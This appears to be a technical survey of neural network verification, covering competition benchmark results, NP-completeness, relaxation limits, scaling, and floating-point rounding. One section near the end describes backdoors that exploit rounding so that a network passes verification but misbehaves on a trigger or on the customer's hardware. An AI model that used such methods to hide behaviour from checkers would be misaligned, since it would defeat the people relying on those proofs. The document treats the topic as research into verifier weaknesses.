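The benchmark no longer distinguishes between the best tools. Three have full marks, PyRAT missed one instance and CORA missed three. *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024) explains that the organisers stopped awarding a time bonus in 2024, so speed does not separate the top tools either.

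Even the small differences at the top depend partly on the time limit. The instance that PyRAT missed took NeuralSAT 114 seconds, just under the limit of 116, but nnenum solved it in 1.2 seconds. On two instances of property 1, nnenum needed about a minute and α,β-CROWN about eight seconds. With a limit of 60 seconds, neither NeuralSAT nor nnenum would have had a perfect score.

SobolBox's result is a more serious problem for the benchmark, because SobolBox tests properties without proving them. It spreads test points evenly over the input region, improves the most extreme ones by local search, and reports that the property holds if it finds no violation. Its developer describes these answers as "high-confidence but unsound". On the ACAS Xu networks, 118 of them were right and one was wrong, which gave SobolBox a higher score than NNV, a verifier that does prove properties.

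The competition gives 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one, so guessing loses points on average only if more than about one guess in 16 is wrong. Most properties in the ACAS Xu set either hold or have counterexamples that sampling easily finds. A tool that samples well can therefore score well even though its answers provide no guarantees.

The tools' scores differ much more on other benchmarks from the same competition. Each sat-relu network encodes a random logic formula whose answer the designer already knows. The nn4sys networks replace parts of computer systems, such as database indexes. The table shows each tool's number of correct answers, with a dash where the results list no score.

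| Tool | ACAS Xu, of 186 | sat-relu, of 100 | nn4sys, of 194 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 186 | 100 | 194 |
| NeuralSAT | 186 | 100 | 120 |
| nnenum | 186 | 44 | 22 |
| PyRAT | 185 | 59 | 40 |
| CORA | 183 | 100 | – |
| SobolBox | 161 | 10 | 107 |
| NNV | 110 | 18 | 17 |

The three leading tools on sat-relu proved all 50 of the properties that hold, while nnenum and PyRAT each proved only nine. SobolBox gave 33 wrong answers there and scored zero. A logic formula may have very few solutions, so finding none by sampling is poor evidence that none exists.

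A perfect score on ACAS Xu is a minimum requirement for a verifier of small ReLU networks, but it is a poor predictor of how the tool will perform on other benchmarks. In 2025, nnenum tied for first place on ACAS Xu but finished sixth overall.

Developers can still use the benchmark to check that a change has not introduced a bug, because several independent tools agree on nearly all the answers. Researchers can also count the cases a method examines instead of the instances it solves. By that measure, complete clipping still showed a clear gain on these networks.

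Wooding (2026), in *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation*, announced that the 2026 competition would follow similar procedures, with results due in Lisbon on 24 and 25 July. α,β-CROWN placed first overall and vibecheck second, but the overall ranking combines scores from many benchmarks and doesn't show how either tool did on ACAS Xu. If the organisers kept the same 186 instances, a new tool could at best join the tie for first place on ACAS Xu.

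### Harder copies of the same networks

Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen of George Mason University responded to this problem with Relusplitter, a program that makes existing benchmarks harder. Given a network and a property, it turns stable neurons into unstable ones, producing a network that computes the same function but is harder to verify.

The following example shows how this is possible. Suppose the input z of a ReLU lies between 1 and 3 throughout the region, so the neuron is always on and returns z. The same value can be written as

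z = 2 + max(0, z − 2) − max(0, 2 − z).

A network that computes z in this way gives the same output, but it has two unstable neurons instead of one stable one, because z − 2 and 2 − z both range from −1 to 1. At z = 2, the triangle relaxation allows each new ReLU to output anything from 0 to 0.5, so the verifier's bounds on the result widen from exactly 2 to the range from 1.5 to 2.5. A MIP also needs two binary variables instead of none.

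The copy computes the same function as the original, so the correct answer is the same for both. Several tools have already confirmed the answer for the original ACAS Xu instance, so a tool that gives a different answer for the harder copy probably has a bug.

The 2025 competition included a Relusplitter benchmark with instances from ACAS Xu and three sets of image classifiers. The originals had shorter time limits than in earlier competitions, and each copy had three times as long as its original. The results were far more spread out than on the aircraft networks:

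| Tool | Correct, of 220 |
|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 171 |
| PyRAT | 77 |
| nnenum | 24 |
| CORA | 6 |
| NNV | 4 |

These scores combine all four sources and include some of the original instances, so they don't measure how much harder the ACAS Xu problems became. NeuralSAT, which Nguyen also helps to develop, has no score on this benchmark.

The added difficulty is also artificial. An engineer who wants to verify a network has good reason to avoid unstable neurons, and might train the network to have fewer of them. Developers could also program a verifier to detect split neurons and merge them, which would improve its score without helping on ordinary networks. Relusplitter is therefore better for testing how a tool handles unstable neurons than for predicting its performance on a real application.

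### Tuning to a public set

A fixed, public benchmark also lets developers tune their tools to its problems. VNN-COMP tries to limit this by requiring teams to choose their settings before the organisers release the final test instances. To make that rule effective, its *International Verification of Neural Networks Competition* page asks people who propose benchmarks to generate instances from a random seed. The rule does not prevent such tuning on ACAS Xu, because the networks and ten properties have been public since 2017 and the instances do not change.

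Some tailoring to individual benchmarks is permitted and done openly. NNV's developers say they choose a different approach for each benchmark, and according to its description, PyRAT also uses settings that vary with the benchmark. Such tailoring makes the results harder to apply to a new problem, because a user with an unfamiliar network will not have settings that an expert has already tested on it.

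NeuralSAT is evidence that such tuning is unnecessary for a perfect score. It solved all 186 instances, and its developers say it runs on a wide range of the competition's benchmarks without any tuning. But developers have tested their ideas on these 45 networks for years, and may have tuned their tools to them indirectly by keeping the default settings and splitting rules that worked well.

Kaulen and colleagues' ideas for future competitions include reducing tuning and designing benchmarks to track progress from one year to the next. For the ACAS Xu networks, one remedy would be to keep the networks but draw new input regions each year using a secret random seed. The difficulty would be choosing regions that still describe meaningful encounters.

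## Why exact verification has scaled poorly

In a 2025 competition, the best verifiers answered every ACAS Xu question within two minutes. One of the entrants, α,β-CROWN, also answered all 18 questions about an image classifier 10,000 times as large as an ACAS Xu network, but only 125 of 200 about vision transformers five times as large. Size alone therefore doesn't explain which networks a verifier can handle. Exact verification scales poorly because the problem is hard in the worst case, the relaxations are loose, and many modern networks have thousands of inputs or contain operations that a mixed integer linear program can't represent exactly.

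### Logic puzzles as neural networks

Katz and colleagues argued that searching for a counterexample is NP-complete. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which a "yes" comes with evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. An NP-complete problem is in NP and is at least as hard as every other NP problem, so a polynomial-time method for one NP-complete problem would lead to polynomial-time methods for all of NP. Most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists, but nobody has proved that it doesn't.

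The argument starts from 3-SAT, a logic problem that is already known to be NP-complete. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each with three parts joined by "or". Each part is a true/false variable or its negation, and the question is whether some choice of values makes every clause true. Katz and colleagues turn the formula into a network with one input per variable, where 1 means true and 0 means false. They use three building blocks, which they call gadgets:

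- "Not" is 1 − x.
- "Or" is 1 − max(0, 1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃), where the q's are the three parts of a clause.
- "And" adds up the outputs of all the clauses.

The "or" gadget needs the ReLU. If all three parts are 0, the ReLU returns 1 and the gadget returns 0. If at least one part is 1, the ReLU returns 0 and the gadget returns exactly 1. The output condition requires the gadgets' outputs to add up to the number of clauses. An input that meets this condition gives a solution to the formula, so a fast verifier would also be a fast 3-SAT solver.

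Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, illustrate this with a three-clause formula: (A or B or C), (not A or B or not C) and (not B or C or D). The total must be 3.

| A, B, C, D | Sum of the parts in each clause | Clause outputs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 1, 0 | 2, 2, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 3 |
| 1, 0, 1, 0 | 2, 0, 2 | 1, 0, 1 | 2 |
| ½, ½, ½, ½ | 1½, 1½, 1½ | 1, 1, 1 | 3 |

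The last row shows a problem. Setting every input to ½ produces the right total for any formula, including those with no solution, so the network needs another gadget to exclude fractions. Katz and colleagues proposed

max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε)

for a small ε, with the requirement that the result lie between 0 and ε. But if ε = 0.1 and x = 0.5, both ReLUs return zero and the gadget accepts the fraction. Sälzer and Lange point out that it accepts every x from 0 to 1. Their replacement is

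max(0, ½ − x) + max(0, x − ½) − ½,

which must equal 0. The two ReLUs add up to the distance between x and ½, and that distance is ½ only when x is 0 or 1. (A later version of the Reluplex paper has its own repair.)

Sälzer and Lange also found a gap in the half of the proof meant to show that the problem belongs to NP. Katz and colleagues used a counterexample as the evidence that one exists, but did not show that some counterexample has few enough digits to check quickly. Sälzer and Lange instead use the on/off pattern of the ReLUs. Given this pattern, a linear program can find the input, and standard results on linear programming guarantee one with few enough digits. The problem is therefore NP-complete, as Katz and colleagues claimed, although their original proof was flawed.

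Simple networks don't avoid the difficulty. Sälzer and Lange prove that the problem is already NP-hard (at least as hard as every problem in NP) for one hidden layer and one output. Their network computes

y = Σ |xᵢ − ½| − Σ max(0, 1 − sⱼ),

where sⱼ is the sum of the parts in clause j and two ReLUs compute each absolute value. With n variables, the condition is y = n/2. Each variable contributes at most ½, and only at 0 or 1, while each unsatisfied clause subtracts something. The three rows above give y = 2, 1 and 0, so only the real solution reaches the required value of 2. This network has just 11 ReLUs.

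The problem also stays NP-hard when every weight and bias must be either zero, one fixed negative number or one fixed positive number.

### What NP-completeness leaves open

NP-completeness concerns the hardest cases as problems grow. It doesn't establish how long any particular network takes to verify, or even that typical networks are hard. For example, three tools solved all 100 instances of the competition's sat-relu benchmark, whose networks use gadgets like these to encode random 3-SAT formulas. According to Kaulen and colleagues, the formulas have up to 100 variables and at most five clauses per variable, which means up to 700 ReLUs in a single hidden layer.

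The aircraft networks were also much easier to verify than their 2³⁰⁰ possible on/off patterns suggest, because Katz and colleagues often had to split on only about 10% of the 300 ReLUs. Splitting on 30 ReLUs could still produce about a billion cases if the solver had to follow every branch to the end, but proving property 4 took only about 570 splits per network.

Part of the explanation is that most patterns match no input. The 50 neurons of the first layer can cut a five-dimensional box into at most 2.4 million pieces. Within each piece, the next layer's weighted sums are linear functions of the same five inputs, so that layer can cut the piece into at most 2.4 million smaller ones. Six layers give at most about 10³⁸ pieces, which is far too many to check one by one but a tiny fraction of the 10⁹⁰ patterns. The 3-SAT construction needs a separate input for every variable, so little follows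 from it about networks with only five inputs.

### The convex relaxation barrier

Loose relaxations are a more practical obstacle. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, studied methods that replace each activation function with a convex region containing it. These include CROWN, the symbolic bounds in Neurify and several others that had looked quite different. The tightest such region for a ReLU is the triangle, so none of these methods can beat a linear program built from triangles, a limit known as the convex relaxation barrier.

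Salman and colleagues prove that working with the dual problem runs into the same limit. For ReLUs and many other activation functions, the best bound it can give equals that of the tightest relaxation. The dual method works directly on the original network, without any triangles. It penalizes violations of each of the network's equations and chooses the penalty weights that give the best bound.

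They then measured how much a perfect relaxation would help. They solved the linear programs exactly for a range of digit and photograph classifiers, which took more than 22 years of processor time. The size of change at which an attack fooled the classifier was consistently 1.5 to 5 times the size that the relaxation could prove safe for the same image. The exact linear program improved only slightly on an existing faster method.

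A gap between the relaxation's result and the attack's could mean that the relaxation is loose or that the attack missed smaller changes that would fool the network. For some networks, mixed integer programming gave the exact share of images that an attacker could fool. The relaxation's result was far from that share too, so a weak attack does not explain the gap on those networks.

The barrier applies only to methods that relax each activation function separately and consider only the weighted sum it receives. It does not apply to semidefinite programs or to Anderson and colleagues' inequalities over the individual inputs. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) describes a fast propagation method based on such inequalities and reports that it outperformed the strongest possible method subject to the barrier. Case splitting and cutting planes also overcome the barrier. An exact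 verifier therefore needs more splits because of the barrier, and the number of splits can grow exponentially.

### How errors grow with depth

Loose bounds in one layer make the triangles in the next layer larger. A network of identical stages shows how quickly this can happen. Each stage takes a number t, computes

y = max(0, t) − max(0, t − 0.5),

and passes 4y − 1 to the next stage as its t. If t starts between −1 and 1, then y lies between 0 and 0.5, so the next t is again between −1 and 1. The true ranges are the same at every stage, but the linear program's ranges are not:

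| Stage | Range of t, linear program | Range of y, linear program | True range of y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 to 1 | −0.25 to 0.75 | 0 to 0.5 |
| 2 | −2 to 2 | −0.75 to 1.25 | 0 to 0.5 |
| 3 | −4 to 4 | −1.75 to 2.25 | 0 to 0.5 |
| 6 | −32 to 32 | −15.75 to 16.25 | 0 to 0.5 |

The width doubles at each stage, so after six stages it is 64 times too large. If the verifier computed the exact range of t before each stage, the error would stay at a factor of two. This is why tightening the bounds layer by layer can save so much time. The same mechanism operates in trained networks, though the error needn't grow as fast as it does in this artificial one.

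### Why unstable neurons matter more than parameters

Only unstable neurons add cases, so if there are k of them, a verifier needs at most 2ᵏ linear programs, however many parameters the network has. Sälzer and Lange prove a version of this, showing that verification takes polynomial time when the number of ReLUs has a fixed limit.

In Tjeng and colleagues' tests, a network with over 100,000 ReLUs took far less time to verify than one with 500. The number of unstable neurons didn't predict every result, but it is a better guide than the number of parameters, which doesn't depend on the input region. The same network can be easy to verify when only one pixel is allowed to change and impractical to verify when all of them are.

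### Images, attention and other operations

ACAS Xu networks have only five inputs, which makes input splitting practical. A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 input values, far too many for this method. Verifiers of image networks can split on unstable neurons instead, but there may be thousands of them.

Transformers add a different difficulty. They divide an image into patches, or a text into short pieces called tokens, and an operation called attention sets how much each piece draws on every other. For each pair of pieces, the network multiplies numbers computed from one by numbers computed from the other. A softmax turns the results into weights, which the network multiplies by further numbers that also depend on the input.

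The product of two variables is not piecewise linear. If p and q each lie between −1 and 1, the tightest convex relaxation allows their product to be anything from −1 to 1 when both are 0, although the true product is 0. Splitting p at zero halves the largest possible error but does not remove it. An ordinary branch-and-bound search may therefore keep splitting without reaching an exact answer, because a product never becomes exactly linear, as a ReLU does after one split.

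Softmax also makes transformers harder to verify. Later layers use its output, so the verifier has to bound its exponentials and divisions, whereas it can often leave out a softmax at the end of a classifier.

The number of these operations grows with the square of the input's length. A 32 by 32 image split into 8 by 8 patches has 16 of them, which gives 256 pairs for each attention unit, or head. A typical language model reading 1,000 tokens compares each token with itself and all the earlier ones, or about half a million pairs per head in every layer.

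Networks without attention can also be hard to verify if they use other unusual operations. A 2025 benchmark consisted of traffic-sign classifiers that reduce most numbers to +1 or −1. α,β-CROWN was the only tool with a score on it, and it found violations in 43 of the 45 instances but could not prove that the other two had none.

### The reach of verifiers in 2025

The table shows α,β-CROWN's results on selected benchmarks from Kaulen and colleagues, ordered by network size. The settled instances include both proofs and counterexamples.

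| Networks | Parameters | Inputs that vary | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | one pixel to all 150,528 values | 18 of 18 |
| Image generators | 0.5–68 million | 5 | 21 of 21 |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 175 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 129 of 200 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 125 of 200 |
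| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Neural controller (lsnc-relu) | 275 | 6 | 80 of 80 |

A perfect score on 18 properties of VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014 with 138 million parameters, doesn't show that a verifier can handle networks of that size in general. Some of the properties allow only one pixel to change, which leaves most of the network almost fixed. The image generators are also large, but only five inputs vary.

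Other rows understate what verifiers can do. The benchmark's designers removed the CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and transformer instances that a basic version of CROWN could prove, as well as the transformer instances for which an attack found a counterexample. The 62.5% success rate therefore covers only the hard cases that remained, each with a 100-second limit.

The transformers were already much simpler than those used in practice. They have two or three layers with three attention heads each, and the designers replaced layer normalization, a standard operation, with one that is easier to verify. The two models classify only about 60% of unaltered CIFAR-10 photographs correctly.

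The image generators in the 2026 competition were no larger than those of 2025. Language models are far larger. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters, about nine million times as many as the larger of the two transformers.

The competition has a language benchmark, safeNLP, but the proof doesn't cover the language model. That model, Sentence-BERT, turns each sentence into a list of numbers, which the benchmark shortens to 30 numbers. A small network with 128 hidden neurons then classifies the list, for example as a question about whether the user is talking to a machine. The designers generate rewordings of a sentence and take the smallest box that contains the lists for all of them. The verifier proves that the small network gives the right label everywhere in that box.

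α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 instances. But a rewording that nobody generated may fall outside the box, and the proof doesn't cover how Sentence-BERT produced the numbers. The designers suggest using such verified classifiers as filters in front of larger models, which is a much smaller claim than verifying the larger models themselves.

### Ways around the problem

Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this usually makes them less accurate. Salman and colleagues write that the training method Xiao and colleagues used to speed up verification "compromises on the performance of the network". The residual network that Tjeng and colleagues verified so quickly misclassified 73% of unaltered photographs, while ordinary classifiers for the same dataset misclassify fewer than 10%. That network had to withstand fairly large changes to each image, and accuracy falls less when the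 guarantee covers smaller changes. In Tsay's experiments on small networks, mild training penalties even reduced the error, but nobody has shown that this holds for large modern models.

Another approach is to verify a large network in parts. The verifier chooses a condition on the values passed from one part to the next, proves that the first part's outputs always meet it, and assumes it when checking the second part. This is known as assume-guarantee reasoning, and in 2025 NeuralSAT's developers published a method that uses it.

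The network of identical stages is an ideal case for splitting the proof. The condition is that t stays between −1 and 1, and each stage needs a proof about only two ReLUs. Six small proofs with at most four patterns each replace one problem with up to 4,096. This works because only one number passes between stages. An ACAS Xu network passes 50 numbers from layer to layer, and a large language model passes thousands for every token. Bounding each number separately would discard the relationships between them, which is what made the bounds loose. A condition that preserved those relationships could be as hard to find as the original proof.

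Probabilistic guarantees scale best because they require only running the network. If 3,000 random inputs all satisfy a property, we can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% of inputs violate it. The same number of tests is enough whether the network has five inputs or five million. However, the guarantee covers only inputs drawn at random in the same way, so it doesn't apply to inputs chosen by an attacker.

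The one-input network with the narrow spike shows how weak a statistical claim can be. The claim is true even though the property is false, because the network's output exceeds 1 on only 0.04% of the inputs. The 3,000 tests would miss the spike about 30% of the time.

NNV uses a more refined version called conformal prediction, which uses sample outputs to build a region that will contain a new output with a chosen probability. This probably explains why NNV reported that 190 of 200 properties held for the CIFAR-100 classifiers. α,β-CROWN reported violations for 29 of the same 200, so the tools must have disagreed on at least 19. NNV had the highest score under Kaulen and colleagues' strictest rule for accepting counterexamples. When they allowed a rounding tolerance of one millionth, 19 of NNV's answers counted as wrong and its score fell to zero.

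### Could proofs cover advanced AI?

Some researchers want to use proofs for far more capable systems. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out a general plan with three components: a world model that describes mathematically how the AI affects its surroundings, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a proof others can check. The guarantee may be a limit on the probability of harm instead of a claim that harm is impossible. Clark Barrett, who helped create Reluplex, is a co-author.

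The proof doesn't have to cover every weight of a large model, so the poor scaling of network verifiers is a weaker objection to this plan than it seems. For instance, a large model could design a small controller, and the verifier would check only the controller. Proofs are also easier to check than to find, so a capable AI might search for a proof that a simple, trusted program confirms.

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects mainly to the world model. A proof is about symbols, so it applies to the physical world only as far as those symbols describe it correctly. He argues that models of people, biology or society are too incomplete for strong guarantees, and that nobody can measure the starting conditions in enough detail, problems that faster verifiers wouldn't solve.

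The two positions differ most on open-ended systems. Engineers may be able to write a world model good enough for a useful proof about a machine with a narrow task and well-understood physics. But for an AI that advises millions of people, nobody has written a model of the consequences or a precise definition of acceptable harm, so a verifier would have nothing adequate to check.

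## Proofs over real numbers, networks in floating point

An exact verifier proves a statement about a network that computes with real numbers, but computers run networks in floating point, which rounds most results. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) lists α,β-CROWN, Marabou, NeuralSAT, nnenum, CORA and NNV among the verifiers that ignore rounding both in the network and in their own calculations. A proof can therefore be wrong because rounding led the verifier to miscalculate a bound. Even if every bound is correct, the proven property can fail when the network runs, because rounding can slightly change the network's outputs.

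### What rounding does to a sum

A floating-point number has a fixed number of significant binary digits. Single precision, the usual format for neural networks, has 24, and double precision has 53. The next number after 2²⁴ that single precision can store is 2²⁴ + 2. A computer that works out

2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴

from left to right in single precision rounds 2²⁴ + 1 back to 2²⁴ and returns 0. In double precision it returns 1. A network containing this sum can behave differently in the two formats, although its weights are the same.

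The order of addition matters too. Slides by Attila Szász for Continental (2025) give an example in double precision, where the exact answer is 2⁵³ + 2:

| Order of addition | Computed result | Interval from a careful verifier |
|---|---|---|
| (2⁵³ + 1) + 1 | 2⁵³ | 2⁵³ to 2⁵³ + 4 |
| (1 + 1) + 2⁵³ | 2⁵³ + 2 | exactly 2⁵³ + 2 |

The verifier in the last column rounds every lower limit down and every upper limit up, so its interval always contains the exact answer. But if the verifier adds the numbers in the second order and the deployed network adds them in the first, the network returns 2⁵³, which lies outside the verifier's interval.

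Szász, Balázs Bánhelyi and Márk Jelasity therefore distinguish two kinds of soundness. A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds contain the exact, real-valued output, and practically sound if they contain whatever the deployed network returns. The verifier in the example is theoretically sound but not practically sound. In *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, Tsao and Talbot also describe a significant gap between soundness in theory and in implementation.

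A network file normally doesn't specify the order of addition. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) points out that exchange formats such as ONNX, which the verification competition uses, omit the details needed to determine the output exactly. The same file can give slightly different scores on a CPU and a GPU.

### Tolerances inside a MIP solver

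Mixed integer programming solvers also work in floating point. They accept solutions that break a constraint very slightly, because rounding would otherwise make them reject correct ones. They also accept a binary variable that is not quite 0 or 1.

The size of the error depends on the constants in the encoding. One of the inequalities for a ReLU is h ≤ u·a, where h is the output, u is the upper bound on the input, and a = 0 means the neuron is off. If the solver accepts a = 0.00001 as zero, a neuron that should be off can output up to 0.00001u. That is negligible when u = 1, but if the encoding sets u to 1,000,000 for every neuron, a neuron can output 10 while its input is negative. Tight bounds therefore make the answer more reliable as well as faster to find.

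Extra freedom of this kind mostly produces false counterexamples, which the verifier can catch by running the network on the proposed input. A false proof is harder to notice. MIPVerify, the program by Tjeng and colleagues, reports an image as robust if the smallest margin the solver finds is positive. If the true minimum is −0.0000001 and rounding adds 0.0000002, MIPVerify reports the image as robust when it is not. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, allowed for an error of 0.000003 either way in the minimum that MIPVerify computed with Gurobi.

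### Inputs that contradict a proof

Errors that small matter only when a property barely holds, and Jia and Rinard went looking for such cases. They trained two small image classifiers, one for digits and one for photographs, and took 32 test images for each that MIPVerify had proved robust. Their search has three steps:

1. Darken the image until MIPVerify can only just prove it robust.
2. Use MIPVerify to find the permitted change that brings the classifier closest to an error.
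3. Add random changes of at most 0.0000002 to patches of pixels, and keep those that bring the error closer.

The third step exploits rounding. When Jia and Rinard changed a single pixel by up to a millionth, the scores jumped irregularly, although no ReLU switched on or off.

They ran each classifier with five implementations of convolution from the PyTorch library, which gave 320 combinations of image and implementation. In 82 of them, the search found a misclassified image inside the region that MIPVerify had declared safe. In 18 cases, the input from step 2 was already misclassified and needed no random search. The success rate varied greatly with the implementation. The search succeeded on 25 of the 32 photographs with Winograd convolution, which is faster but less accurate, and on only one of the 32 digits with one of the matrix-multiplication versions.

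These were ordinary trained networks, but the images were not a random sample, since the search had adjusted each one to the limit of what MIPVerify could prove. CROWN, an incomplete verifier, proved 29 of the 32 original digit images robust and none of the darkened ones. Its loose bounds acted as a safety margin. To make CROWN produce a false proof, Jia and Rinard had to build a network in which a score of 0.0000001 decides the class.

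Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, built a network in which rounding changes the output completely. One of its neurons adds a huge number ω, the number −ω, and 1. The exact sum is 1, and the deployed network computes it correctly because it adds the 1 last. If a solver adds the 1 earlier, the 1 is lost to rounding and the sum is 0. The solver then treats the neuron as always off and misses a whole region of inputs that the network assigns to another class.

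Zombori and colleagues tried 8,500 versions of this network, with ω between 2⁵⁴ and 2⁷⁰. MIPVerify wrongly declared every one safe, whether it used Gurobi, CPLEX or GLPK as its solver. Weights that large would look suspicious to anyone inspecting the network, so they also spread ω over 20 or 50 layers. For the smallest ω, the weights then need to average only about 6.5 over 20 layers or 2.1 over 50. At that value, MIPVerify still declared more than 92% of the disguised networks safe with all three solvers, and at larger values it declared all of them safe.

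Such a network can serve as a backdoor, hidden behaviour that a chosen trigger sets off. Zombori and colleagues demonstrate this with a digit classifier. Their trigger is the top left pixel, which is black in every image of the dataset. The classifier passes verification as if the backdoor were absent. A tiny random change to the weights defeats this attack, but they expect that others exist.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity designed backdoors triggered by the machine rather than the input. These backdoors use sums like the ones above to detect the precision or the order of addition, so a network can behave well on the verifier's computer and badly on the customer's. According to the slides from Continental, no existing neural network verifier is sound for floating point. Murray lists a handful of exceptions, but he agrees that any verifier can fail if the hardware's arithmetic differs from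 what the verifier assumes.

Murray's experiments help distinguish natural failures from engineered ones. He tested a certifier that James Tobler and colleagues had formally verified. It calculates in exact fractions, so it makes no rounding errors itself. On three ordinary single-precision networks, he found false certificates only for input changes smaller than about 0.000002. At the sizes of change that people normally test, he searched every certified test image and found no false certificates.

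Murray then added a constant of 1,000,000 to each neuron in the last hidden layer of the digit classifier and subtracted its effect from the output. In exact arithmetic this changes almost nothing, but in single precision the large numbers make rounding errors about a million times larger. Accuracy fell from 98.40% to 98.33%. The certifier still approved 9,549 of the 10,000 test images, but for 24 of those he found a nearby image that the network classified differently. A photograph classifier altered in the same way had 370 false certificates, or 7.9% of the total.

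Rounding is therefore unlikely to overturn a proof about a network that its owner trained in good faith, provided the property holds with some margin. But rounding is a serious weakness if a regulator relies on a proof about a network from a supplier with a motive to deceive.

### Counterexamples that depend on the machine

Rounding has also caused trouble without a deliberate attack. When the organisers of VNN-COMP 2025 reran the counterexamples submitted by tools, they found some that violated the property on one machine and satisfied it on another. Kaulen and colleagues therefore published two sets of scores. In the first, a counterexample counts only if it violates the property on the organisers' machine with no tolerance, while in the second it can fall short of a violation by up to 0.000001.

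| Tool | Score, exact | Score, with tolerance | Wrong answers, exact | Wrong answers, with tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,566.9 | 1,600.0 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,430.2 | 1,360.1 | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 1,228.4 | 1,218.5 | 0 | 2 |
| CORA | 987.2 | 954.6 | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 796.4 | 697.3 | 0 | 19 |
| nnenum | 740.3 | 740.8 | 0 | 0 |
| SobolBox | 593.3 | 529.0 | 55 | 437 |

The tolerance changed 433 answers from right to wrong. Each tool's count of accepted proofs fell by exactly the number of its new errors, so all 433 were claims that a property holds. SobolBox, which only samples, gave 382 of them. The ranking barely changed, with nnenum overtaking NNV for fifth place.

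A "wrong" answer in the last column may still be a correct proof, because a judge who allows a numerical tolerance can accept a counterexample that does not violate the property. For example, the output of the two-neuron network y = max(0, x) − max(0, x − 0.5) never exceeds 0.5, so the property that y stays below 0.5000005 is true. But a judge who allows a tolerance of 0.000001 would accept x = 0.5 as a counterexample, since y is then only 0.0000005 below the limit. A tool that had correctly proved the property would lose 150 points.

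Ladner and colleagues describe a new rule for 2026 that removes this problem. The input of a counterexample must now lie exactly inside the permitted region. If the output misses the violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets full points, but its counterexample cannot overturn another tool's proof. The organisers rerun every counterexample with fixed software versions on an ordinary processor. This makes the verdict reproducible, though Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that a borderline case could come out differently on another setup.

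Comparing tools also fails to expose an error they all share. Benchmarks with known answers, such as SoundnessBench and sat-relu, avoid this problem. Kaulen and colleagues plan to explore using such answers as ground truth in future competitions.

### Proofs that allow for rounding

**Exact fractions.** A verifier that calculates with fractions makes no rounding errors. Jia and Rinard see three difficulties with an exact MIP solver. It would probably be too slow. The bounds and constants in the encoding would also have to be exact, and no verifier they knew of had attempted that. And the result would apply only to a network that also runs in exact arithmetic, which no deep learning library they knew of provides. Murray gives an example of how slow exact arithmetic can be. For one photograph classifier, bounding how strongly each layer can amplify a change took tens of hours in exact fractions.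 A double-precision calculation that tracked its own rounding error took 19.5 seconds and gave practically the same numbers.

The usual alternative is outward rounding, which rounds every lower limit down and every upper limit up. With three decimal places, 1/3 becomes the interval from 0.333 to 0.334. PyRAT rounds this way and finished third in both the 2025 and 2026 competitions, so a tool can take this precaution and still be competitive.

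Outward rounding accounts for rounding errors in the verifier's own calculation. To cover the deployed network, the verifier must also widen its bounds by the largest rounding error each network operation could introduce. Jia and Rinard warn that such an allowance is valid only for the implementation it models. Switching to Winograd convolution or a shorter number format can invalidate it, so they want verification results to be reported with the implementations they cover.

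A few tools make such an allowance, including FMIPVerify, which uses mixed integer programming. According to Murray, its developers evaluated it on digit and clothing images shrunk to 7 by 7 pixels, with networks about a tenth the size of his.

A neural network implemented in C can be checked with general tools for verifying C programs, which already model floating point bit by bit. These tools can catch faults that don't appear in real arithmetic. For example, the activation function x / (|x| + 1) should never fall as x rises, but Manino and colleagues show that in single precision it drops from 0.9375 to about 0.93749994 when x goes from 15 to 15.000003.

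Manino and colleagues collected 912 such programs in a benchmark called NeuroCodeBench 2.0, ranging from single functions to networks with 170,000 parameters, and ran eight leading software verifiers on them. On average, the tools gave a correct answer for 11% of the programs and a wrong one for 3%, so roughly one definite answer in five was wrong. The tools could not reliably handle more than one layer at a time. Supplying them with explicit code for the mathematical functions hardly helped.

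**A separate allowance.** Murray's method is much faster because it asks a simpler question. It starts from a Lipschitz constant L, a number that limits how quickly the margin between two classes can change as the input changes. In exact arithmetic, an image is robust to changes of size ε if its margin is greater than L·ε. A network in floating point has no such constant, because rounding can shift its output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. Murray therefore keeps the constant for the exact network and requires

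margin > L·ε + rounding allowance,

where the allowance covers every input within ε of the image. The basic version works the allowance out from the weights. A refined version tightens it by running the network in double precision before deployment and measuring the values inside.

The table shows the percentage of test images that each method classified correctly and proved robust. ERAN is an older verifier that accounts for rounding at every operation. Murray modified it to count less rounding than the released version, so its single-precision figures are generous.

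| Images | Murray, exact arithmetic | Murray, basic allowance | Murray, refined | ERAN, exact arithmetic | ERAN, single precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 95.40 | 95.17 | 95.31 | 97.09 | 96.73 |
| Clothing | 79.54 | 78.47 | 79.08 | 49.43 | 17.49 |
| Letters and digits | 71.25 | 68.33 | 70.06 | 54.54 | 0.69 |
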